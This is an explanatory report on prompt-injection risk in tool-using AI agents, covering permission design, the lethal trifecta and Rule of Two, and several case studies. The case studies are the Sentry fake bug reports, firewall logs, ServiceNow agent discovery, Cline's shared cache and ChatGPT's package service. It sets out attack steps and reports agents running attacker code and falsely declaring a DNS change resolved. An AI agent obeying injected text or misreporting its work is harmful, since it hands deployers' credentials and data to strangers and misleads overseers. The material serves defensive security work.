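# Common mistakes in deploying AI agents that use tools: shared permissions, unchecked tool output, missing records and overstated security

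## Why text that an agent reads can change what it does

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks a tool, the program calls it and returns the result, and the model picks again. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query, a shell command or an email sender. The agent's tool grant is the set of tools it may call, along with their credentials and limits. Agents now answer support tickets, fix software bugs and screen job applications. In each of these jobs, the agent reads text written by strangers while holding credentials that belong to its deployer, the person or organisation that runs it.

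A chatbot without tools can only suggest actions, such as opening the calendar or sending an email. The user carries them out and, as Granados put it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), becomes its hands. This is slow, but the user might notice that a request to summarise a web page has led to a suggestion to forward the payroll file. An agent takes most of its steps without a person involved.

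Giving a model tools used to mean writing custom code for every system. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this as a reason for introducing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the company's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the standard. The version released that month brings MCP's authorisation into line with the login systems that companies already use. It also shifts critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, as SecurityWeek reported in *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026). Better logins control which servers an agent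 can reach and in whose name, but they don't change how the text those servers return affects the model.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to compare new applications with the job description and pick five applicants to interview. The program that runs the agent assembles a text containing the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools, followed by the recruiter's request. It then sends this text to the model.

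The model can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and the values to pass to it, in this case to fetch a particular application. The program recognises the call, runs the function with the company's credentials, and appends the result, here a complete CV, to the same text. The program then sends the whole text back to the model, which writes its next call. That call might fetch another application or send a candidate an invitation. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

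In this account, ordinary code carries out every action. The model never accesses the database or the mailbox directly, so that code could always refuse a request. But the model chooses what to do next based on all the accumulated text, which includes both the deployer's instructions and the CV. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream containing the system prompt, the user's messages, fetched pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Labels called role tags divide the stream and mark each part as system, user, tool output and so on. The model provider's software inserts these tags and normally neutralises any imitations that a user types.

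### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Suppose a candidate adds a request to their CV, in white letters on a white page, to be put through to interview. A recruiter who opens the file won't see the request, but the software that extracts the text will pass it to the model screening the CVs. If the model complies, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in content a model reads to make it do what the writer wants instead of what its user wants. David C uses a hidden line in a CV to introduce the problem to security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

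The injection in the CV is indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only leaves text where the system will read it. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model.

Direct injection was the first form to be named. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, would abandon the translation if the sentence contained a conflicting instruction. Warning the model that the text might contain such tricks did not help. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, traced it to developers appending a customer's text to their own instructions and sending the result as one string.

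At that stage the victim was usually a translation service or a novelty Twitter bot, and the attacker was its own user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when someone other than the user prompts the model. They found that Bing Chat, running as a sidebar in Microsoft's browser, could pick up instructions from the page a person was viewing, even when the instructions were invisible to that person. A stranger's text could also arrive through pages promoted up the search rankings, emails that an assistant processes automatically, or code that a programming tool imports. They argued that when a model with tools processes retrieved text, the deployer should think of it as close to executing arbitrary code.

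Content is untrusted in this sense if someone outside the deployer's control could have written or changed it. This includes web pages and even the text entered in the name field of a web form.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. A website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it, and the visitor supplies input that the database runs as a further command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the command with a placeholder in it and send the visitor's input separately, and the database engine uses that input only as a value to fill the placeholder, whatever it contains.

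In a 2022 post, Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 variant already had separate fields for the two, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that such a design looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison had already written that a competent engineer knows how to prevent SQL injection, but that nobody could offer a reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

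David C's post explains why prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has. A database executes instructions and stores or compares data, so a fix can enforce the difference between them. A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text, and it uses both instructions and data as text to predict from. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, mark the data sections, or scan the input for attacks, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the same failure "instruction boundary collapse" and list it among six basic weaknesses of agent design.

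The NCSC post is mainly a warning about expectations. David C had noticed that people with experience in web security tended to assume that prompt injection was the same problem as SQL injection. Someone who believes that will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query and may think they have bought one. Even SQL injection took a long time to fix. People first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

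Nothing inside a current model guarantees the separation, but this does not mean that injections must succeed often. They could in principle succeed very rarely even against a model with no enforced boundary, so their success rate has to be measured.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. The phrase builds on a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

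Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were kept there too. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the user did not, and the billing information was lost.

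According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. When someone tricks a program like this into using authority that they lack themselves, the program is called a confused deputy.

Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and found none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated reason. An agent that summarises web pages can go wrong in the same way. At first, a hostile page can do no worse than spoil a summary. Then a colleague connects the company mailbox so that the agent can email its summaries. An attacker could now use any page the agent fetches to reach the mailbox, although nobody has changed the agent's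 instructions or model.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user provides a token for the output file and the company provides one for the statistics file, so the compiler never needs to apply the company's authority to a name the user supplied. David C argues that the comparison with a language model ends here, because a programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy but a model's confusion arises from how it reads text. The deployer therefore has to assume that some confusion will remain and restrict what the model can do. The NCSC post emphasizes limits in ordinary code and adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

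The principle behind that advice is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They said its main benefit was to limit the damage from an accident or an error. They cared about damage because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws, and testers had found ways into all the general-purpose systems they tried. David C relays a stricter version for agents, in which the model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

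### What the role-confusion study found

If role tags worked as intended, much of this would matter less, because the model would recognize commands inside tool output and not follow them. Ye and colleagues tested whether models rely on the tags to identify the source of text. They wrote text that imitates a model's own reasoning and placed it where only a user's or a third party's words should be. A model has good reason to trust its own reasoning, so one that mistakes the imitation for the real thing would probably act on it with little scrutiny.

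The main experiment used ordinary chat, with no tools. It put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test, to six OpenAI models: two open-weight ones (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b), o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. The plain requests and well-known tricks for getting round refusals succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. With forged reasoning attached, the requests succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two open-weight models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models.

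Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite each forgery to make the same argument in ordinary prose. The average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing only one common two-word phrase lowered it from 61% to 42%.

The rewriting may also have made the arguments less persuasive, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of 51 points, because the quality of the argument hardly mattered in a companion test. Forged reasoning that gave an absurd justification, such as that the request was fine because of the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as forged reasoning that gave a plausible one (60% against 63%).

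The drop from 61% to 10% concerns people trying to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot, so it isn't direct evidence about agents that read web pages. Ye and colleagues tested agents separately. They gave an agent a command shell and a file of secrets, asked it to summarise one of 100 Wikipedia pages, and hid an order in the page to send the secrets to an outside server. Orders written to look like a user's request succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In the attack they print in full, the user had told the agent to beware of malicious commands in the page.

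The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the role of a text from the internal activity of four open-weight models. The training used neutral web text, with the same passage wrapped in each of five role tags so that only the tag could account for any difference. When the researchers then put real user messages inside tool tags, the classifiers still scored the text as 76% to 88% user and never as more than 20% tool output. In 1,000 further attacks on an agent, they kept the hidden command fixed and varied the words around it, in some cases adding a claim that the user was speaking. The command succeeded 2% of the time when it scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

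An attacker cannot forge a role tag, but with these models often didn't need to, because text written in the right style had the same effect. Delimiters are weaker still. A developer who puts fetched pages between markers, with a note that nothing between them is an instruction, has only added more text to the stream, and the attacker can add text too. Markers still help, and David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data sections made injection harder. But they only lower an attacker's chances, so it is a mistake to rely on them as one would on a parameterised query.

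It is less certain how far the findings extend to newer and larger models. The four models studied with classifiers had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the attacks targeted models from late 2025. In a later, extended write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues (2026) say that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think those models have learned to resist text that resembles their own reasoning, rather than to recognise where it came from. This is plausible, but it is their impression, and they did not run their classifiers on those models.

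### How likely, and how much damage

How much a deployer should worry depends on how likely an injection is to succeed and what the attacker can do if it does. The hidden line in the CV might be equally likely to fool two agents. If the agent can only return a score, the worst result is an undeserved interview. If it can also search the company's mail and send messages, the attacker could use the same weakness to steal the company's correspondence. David C assesses the possible damage by assuming that the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

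Model developers have had some success in making prompt injection less likely to work. Willison's running log *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, which extends to September 2026, describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison took this as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advised against any deployment in which one successful injection could do irreversible harm.

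That caution is warranted because, even with no successes in 6,000 independent tries, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000 at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that read 20,000 hostile messages would fall for about ten of them. Even that estimate assumes that future attackers are no better than the ones who took part.

The same log covers Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026 to limit the damage an injection can do. It restricts the network requests that could carry a user's data to an attacker, so an attacker may manipulate the model and still have no way to get the data out. OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode does not stop injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads, and that they can still distort an answer.

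Deployers have limited influence over the chance that an attack succeeds, which depends largely on a model someone else trained and on unknown attackers. But they decide which tools and permissions the agent gets, and most of the common mistakes are in that decision. For example, giving a ticket-triage agent an administrator's password instead of read-only access doesn't make it easier to fool, but it gives anyone who fools it an administrator's access.

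## Tracing what outside text can reach

The first task in designing or reviewing an agent is to find out which outsiders can send it text and what it could then do for them. Barak Sternberg, chief executive of the agent-security company Tenet Security, similarly told TechSpective (2026) that companies should find out where their agents run and how much of the agents' data comes from outsiders, then look first at the tools that read public data.

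To build the map, the reviewer lists everything the model will read, with the people who can write to each source, and every tool the agent can call, with the credential behind it. The reviewer then marks each path from an outside writer to a privileged step, meaning one that can change data, spend money, send information out or run code. Outbound channels, which are any means for data to leave the system, need particular care because they are easy to overlook. Data can leave through an email tool, but also in the address of a request for a web page or image.

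The tool list should record what each credential permits, which is often much more than the task needs. OpenAI makes the related point in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take there. A command shell is the extreme case. It is one entry in the list, but it can do whatever the account running it can do, including reading saved passwords and connecting to the internet.

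### A map for one agent

Suppose a software company uses an agent to research technical questions on the web, update customer records when people write in, and fix bugs that show up in the error log. The company starts a fresh run for each job and gives each run its own tools.

| Job | What the agent reads | Who can write it | Tools and credential | What an outside writer can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
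| Research | Web pages | Anyone | Fetch any public web address, without a login | Outbound channel: web requests |
| Ticket updates | Support tickets | Anyone who fills in the contact form | Read and edit customer records, through an account that covers every customer | Privileged step: changing any customer's record |
| Bug fixing | Error log | Anyone who copies the reporting key from the company's website | Shell on a developer's machine, with the developer's own account | Privileged step: running code. Outbound channel: the machine's internet connection |

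Using a fresh run for each job makes a big difference to the last column. Within a run, everything the model has read can affect every later call, so hostile text fetched by one tool can cause damage through another. If the agent did all three jobs in a single run, anyone whose web page the agent read could reach the developer's shell.

The source list should also include text that the agent wrote. If the agent saves a summary of a ticket in the customer's file, the person who wrote the ticket may influence what a later run reads there. The reviewer should therefore list that person as a possible writer of the file.

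### Where text is stored and who wrote it

Strangers can write to web pages, tickets and logs, as the table shows. The usual mistake is to sort these sources by where they are stored. A reviewer who does this will mark web pages as external, but tickets and logs as internal because they sit in password-protected company systems. The ticket system's password limits who can read tickets, but people can submit them without it.

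Sorting sources by where they are stored can also make one look riskier than it is. A staff handbook that only a few employees can edit is safer for an agent to read than the company's own error log, which may contain text from outsiders, even if the handbook is on another company's servers.

Tracing outside text often requires checking individual fields. In a single log entry, the company's server may have written the time while a visitor's browser supplied the error message. Only the message is untrusted, but an agent that reads the entry reads both fields.

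### The Sentry case

Sentry collects error reports from software. When a web page fails in someone's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report with a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which identifies the project. The browser needs this key, so the site's owner includes it in the page's code, where any visitor can find it.

Sentry's documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* tells customers that the keys are safe to make public because they allow people to submit events but not to read anything, though it acknowledges a risk of abuse. Sentry's help page *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* answers no, on the grounds that someone with the key cannot read, modify or delete data.

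That was a reasonable position when people read the reports, because a stranger who submitted junk would just waste some of an engineer's time. But if an agent reads the reports, anyone who can submit one can put text in front of a model that holds a developer's credentials.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a test in which the company's researchers submitted false error reports to Sentry. The reports contained a supposed fix, made to look like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, took the fix as genuine and ran it. Tenet's test program then ran on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. An attacker's program with the same access could have taken cloud keys and the credentials for private code.

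Sentry's MCP server only retrieves data, and the agent ran the code with a separate tool, its shell. News and Tech Updates' *Tenet's 'Agentjacking' Attack Turns Sentry Errors Into Code Execution* (2026), a repost of a DevOps.com article, suggests that security teams may therefore need to assess an agent's combined permissions. A reviewer who looked only at the Sentry connection would have seen a read-only tool and probably approved it.

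Tenet also told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. TechSpective reported Sternberg's explanation that the agent sees the fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a text by its style, but Tenet did not look inside the models to check.

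#### What the figures measure

Tenet reported three figures that measure different things: 2,388 exposed organisations, more than 100 cases in which agents acted on its reports, and an 85% success rate.

The 2,388 are organisations with a published key that anyone could use to send a false report. Since Sentry's keys are public by design, this mostly shows that these organisations use Sentry in the normal way. The attack also requires that a developer there has connected an agent to Sentry, given it a shell and asked it about errors. Nobody has shown how many of the 2,388 have such a developer.

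The evidence for the 100 is stronger because in those cases an agent ran Tenet's code. Tenet's summary reports more than 100 agents, at organisations ranging from independent developers to Fortune 500 companies. Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. An organisation can run several agents, so the two counts may differ.

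The Hacker News (2026) gives the 85% figure as the success rate "against injected errors" in controlled tests on over 100 organisations. It is therefore a rate per false report that Tenet submitted in its tests, so multiplying it by 2,388 does not show that about 2,000 organisations could be taken over. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the tests covered the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Neither article gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent, so the figure can't be used to compare products.

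Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, attributes the 85% to Claude Code alone and wrongly dates the disclosure to June 17, 2026. Tenet's report is dated June 9, and Vaughan (2026) cites it with that date in *Agentjacking*, a blog post published on June 16. Hackread reports that Tenet's validation period ended on June 17, but Tenet had published its main figures by then.

Tenet launched its product on June 17 and announced $6 million in seed funding the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026), the product simulates an agent's likely next moves and steps in before a risky one happens. Tenet had concluded in its report on the Sentry attack, published eight days earlier, that such attacks can now be caught only while the agent is running, which is when its product works.

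All the numbers come from Tenet, so they call for some caution. The basic mechanism is better supported because Sentry acknowledged it. The claim in the report's title that "nothing catches it" is overstated. The DevOps.com article lists several ordinary measures that could interrupt the attack or limit the harm, such as requiring approval for commands and restricting network access. Tenet itself later recommended blocking outbound connections by default, and said that this alone would stop both the download and the leak.

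#### Sentry's response

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3. Sentry declined to fix the underlying issue, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks a single string. The filter stops little besides copies of Tenet's test. David C warns against relying on such filters because an attacker can rephrase the text in endless ways.

Sentry has a better case on the underlying issue, because its service exists to accept reports from strangers' browsers and can't reliably tell a real crash from a well-made imitation. Sentry also can't see what a customer's agent does with a report. Sternberg doesn't dispute this, though he told TechSpective that it doesn't excuse anyone from responsibility. In practice, the company that connected the agent has to trace what a report can reach, since only that company knows which tools the agent can use.

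The Next Web's *Agentjacking* notes that the same risk exists in support tickets, documentation and GitHub issues, which are public bug reports on the code-hosting site. Tenet also found it in a less likely place, firewall logs, and presented this follow-up at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how Cloudflare's firewall logs the malicious web requests it blocks word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads whatever the attacker put in them.

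In Tenet's demonstration, the agent responded by changing the company's DNS records, the settings that determine where its web traffic and email go, and then reported the problem as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code on the setup that Cloudflare recommends. Although a firewall log is stored internally, it is one of the least trustworthy sources an agent can read, because it consists largely of text from people the firewall is meant to block.

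### Three tests for a dangerous path

Once the map exists, the reviewer has to decide which paths are unacceptable. Three published rules help with this, and they don't always agree.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. A single connection can provide all three. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private code and publish changes that exposed it.

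Meta built on this in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three abilities in a session: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] accessing sensitive systems or private data, and [C] changing state or communicating externally. "Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record. If the job needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

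Under the privilege-drop rule that David C relays, a model keeps only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, a stranger who emails a company has no right to use its internal tools, so a model shouldn't be able to use them while reading the stranger's email. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Applied to the three jobs in the map, the rules give these results:

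| Job | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege-drop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Passes, if the question contains nothing private | Passes with A and C | Passes: the page's author could fetch the same public pages |
| Ticket updates | Passes: no outbound channel | Fails with A, B and C | Fails: a stranger has no right to edit customer records |
| Bug fixing | Fails | Fails with A, B and C | Fails: a website visitor has no right to a developer's shell |

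#### Damage without a leak

The ticket job passes Willison's test even though a hostile ticket could wreck the customer database. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* demonstrates an agent replacing every entry in the email column of a customer table with text encrypted under the attacker's key. A company attacked this way would lose its customers' email addresses without any data leaving its systems. Tenet's change to the DNS records also did harm by altering a setting. Willison wrote the test for data theft, not as a general safety check, but someone who uses it as one would approve the ticket job.

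Even for theft, the pass is reliable only if the search found every outbound channel. If customers can view their own records online, a ticket could get the agent to copy another customer's details into the sender's record, where the sender could log in and read them. Real agents have leaked data through ordinary features like this. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a bot that read proposed code changes and posted secrets in its public replies.

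The Rule of Two flags the ticket job because property C includes changing state. It also flags every agent that has the lethal trifecta, since private data falls under B and external communication under C. A reviewer who has time for only one of these tests should therefore use Meta's Rule of Two.

#### What two properties can still do

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule in which the overlap between any two properties is labeled "Safe". Meta claims only that following the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection. Its claim does not cover spam, excessive privileges or false information in the agent's answers.

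The research job shows why the label is too generous. If the company lets the agent fill in web forms, the agent still has only A and C, but a hostile page could now make it send spam or submit false complaints in the company's name. Even if the agent can't fill in forms, a page could still mislead the employee who asked the question.

The rule also doesn't measure the amount of access. An account has property B whether it can open one customer's record or every record the company holds. Restricting the ticket job from all customers to one would greatly reduce the possible damage but would not change its result under the rule.

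When an agent's configuration changes partway through a session, the pages it has already read stay in its input. Meta says an agent can safely browse the internet and then make a one-way switch to internal systems with its communication disabled. But if the agent can still edit internal records after the switch, a hostile page it read earlier could direct those edits. The switch would have to disable changes as well as communication, which is consistent with Meta's own advice to break the chain from A to B to C.

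If an agent fails, Meta suggests removing the property its job needs least. An email assistant might read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to real data, or send a draft only after a person has checked it. The ticket job needs both tickets and customer records, so the practical choice is to have a staff member approve the edits. For coding agents with access to production systems, Meta proposes filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it. This would be difficult with Sentry because browser reports have no verified author, so the filter would have to discard all of them, including the real ones.

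#### Deciding whose text it is

The privilege-drop rule accounts better for how much access an agent has. Suppose the company replaces its open contact form with one that requires a login, and gives each run a credential that can edit only the sender's own record. Under the Rule of Two, the job would still have three properties and need supervision. The privilege-drop rule would allow the job, because a customer who fools the agent can change only what they could already change themselves. This is the more sensible answer as long as the ticket contains only the customer's words. If the customer has pasted in an email from someone else, the agent is reading that person's text with the customer's privileges.

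The rule's main weakness is that it depends on knowing who wrote the text, and that information is easily lost when one system passes text to another. In a case from Tenet's follow-up, Sentry's own AI, Seer, read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then trusted the fix and ran it. A reviewer who listed Seer as the writer would have given the coding agent far too much privilege. It is safer to treat a summary as the work of the least trusted person whose text went into it.

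The rule also doesn't stop a stranger from misleading people. Even an agent with no privileges can read false error reports and pass on a bad diagnosis, and a developer may act on it.

The rule can also severely limit what an agent can do. A visitor to the company's website can submit an error report but do little else. An agent that read those reports with only a visitor's privileges could not open the company's private code, so it could not fix the bug. If the same run both reads the raw reports and changes the code, no credential can both satisfy the rule and allow the fix.

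## Dividing tool permissions between tasks and agents

A company can still use an agent to fix bugs from public error reports if it splits the job into two runs. The first run reads the raw report and writes a short diagnosis, but has no access to the code. The second run uses the diagnosis to change the code and never opens the report. The company also has to restrict what the diagnosis can contain, or an attacker's text could be copied from the report into the diagnosis and reach the second run.

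Splitting work between two runs only helps if the runs have different permissions. Agents often share permissions in ways that don't show up in any one agent's list of tools. An attacker who fools the agent with fewer permissions can then use the other agent's access.

### How agents come to share permissions

Most sharing starts as a convenience, such as creating one account instead of five. These are five common forms at a software company like the one in the previous section:

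| What the agents share | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| One service account | The research, ticket and bug-fixing agents log in with the same key | The access of all three, by fooling one agent or stealing the key |
| One tool set for a team | An agent that summarises tickets can ask another agent to edit records | The team's most powerful tools, through whichever agent reads the attacker's text |
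| The rights of whoever starts the run | An administrator asks an agent to summarise a stranger's ticket | The administrator's rights |
| One access check at start-up | An agent keeps this morning's access although its task has changed | Access that a fresh check would refuse |
| Storage | A job that reads public bug reports can write to a cache that the release job loads | A way to run code inside the release job |

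Several of these mistakes can occur in one system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes an invented company that uses an agent to handle its procurement. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because every action comes from a trusted identity with valid permission. If the tool had run with its own small set of permissions, the attacker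 could have done much less damage.

The guidance also warns against keys that never change or that several agents share. Someone who steals a shared key can act as any of the agents that use it, and the company can't cancel the key without stopping them all. Sharing keys also makes it hard to tell from the logs which agent did what.

In another invented example, a support-ticket agent includes a scheduling component from a different supplier. The company grants the component broad access at start-up and never checks it again. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on that first decision, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a new check for every request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

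Deployers can give an agent its own rights or have it use those of the person asking, but either choice can fail. If the agent has broad rights of its own, anyone who can give it a task can use them. In one of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT team adds a request to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. If the agent instead uses the rights of the person asking, that employee gains no extra rights. But when an administrator uses the agent, whoever wrote the text it reads can gain the use of the administrator's rights.

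### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a demonstration by its researcher Aaron Costello in which a user with very few rights obtained a record that the system's access rules hid from them.

Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and categorises them. The other can read, create and update records across a large group of tables. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

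| Step | Whose rights applied |
|---|---|
| The user files a ticket containing an instruction to copy a restricted ticket's contents into it | The user's, which allow filing tickets |
| The administrator asks the categorising agent to handle the new ticket | The administrator's |
| The categorising agent reads the instruction, and the platform finds the record agent to carry it out | The administrator's |
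| The record agent reads the restricted ticket and copies its contents into the user's ticket | The administrator's, which allow both |
| The user opens their own ticket and reads the copied contents | The user's, which allow reading their own tickets |

The access rules worked at every step. They would have blocked the user from opening the restricted ticket, but this attempt came from the administrator's session. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and used email to send data out of the system.

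The administrator had not deliberately connected the two agents. By default, ServiceNow put agents published to the same channel in the same team and let each one discover the others. Both available language models supported this. According to AppOmni, most administrators don't know about the components that match agents to tasks.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It later updated its documentation to state the risks more clearly, The Hacker News reported. ServiceNow has a reasonable case. Agents that can find each other can finish a request that none of them could handle alone, and nobody has to build a workflow for each combination. The record agent also did only what the administrator was allowed to do, and customers can change the settings.

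This defence treats the administrator as the person making the request, but the ticket's author had asked for the copy. Under the privilege-drop rule, the run would have had only the author's rights after reading the ticket, so the system would have refused to open the restricted ticket. The defaults are also hard to justify. If a company publishes a harmless agent and adds a powerful one to the same channel months later, it gives the harmless agent new tools without deciding to. ServiceNow could keep the feature but require customers to turn it on.

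AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, but its main recommendations don't require it. It recommends grouping agents into separate teams by task and having a person approve every email and every change to a record. Separate teams would limit an injection to the tools in one team, but wouldn't prevent it. AppOmni says the attack works only when tools run without approval.

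### Permissions shared through infrastructure

Companies can give agents separate accounts and tools and still connect them through the systems they run on. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, did this in December 2025 when they added an agent to sort issues filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

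The triage job's permissions let it read the code and write on issues, but not change the code or see the tokens for publishing releases. But it shared a build cache, where jobs store downloaded software components for later jobs to reuse, with the job that published a test release every night. Someone who took over the triage job could plant altered components in the cache, and the release job would run them with access to the publishing tokens.

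A reviewer could easily have missed the shared cache, because any job in a GitHub repository can use the cache even if its configuration never mentions one. Willison (2026) points out that keeping the release secrets out of the triage job limited what an injection could do there. The shared cache gave an attacker a way around that limit.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. After several attempts to reach the company, Khan published it on February 9 in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Khan had also noticed that a token for publishing test releases could publish the production version. This was because the two extension marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher, and the npm registry tied them to a package that both kinds of release used.

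Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. On February 17, someone used the one that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. This version was available for about eight hours and did little harm, since its only added function was to install a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for.

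Nobody has established how the token was stolen. The Hacker News reports as fact that the attacker went through the cache. Khan found signs of cache tampering in failed release jobs from January 31 to February 3, but describes the triage job only as the most obvious way in. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used this route but doesn't show that this attacker used it. The evidence that the route existed is much stronger, because Cline confirmed it and Khan had tested the injection on a copy of the repository.

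Check Point Research found a similar gap in ChatGPT and described it in a report that OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) dates to September 8, 2026. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that could not contact each other or reach the internet directly. OpenAI let them all reach one internal package service so that they could install software. ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credential in each container could both read and change the labels on stored packages. A container working for one account could therefore leave a message that another account's container could read.

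In Check Point's demonstration, a victim's ChatGPT session picked up instructions from the package service, read the victim's email through a connected Gmail account and returned the contents to the attacker's session, while answering the victim's question as usual. The attack required that the victim had already connected Gmail and then opened a shared conversation, pasted in a prompt or used a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had prepared. TechRadar's headline, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, makes the attack sound easier than it was. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*.

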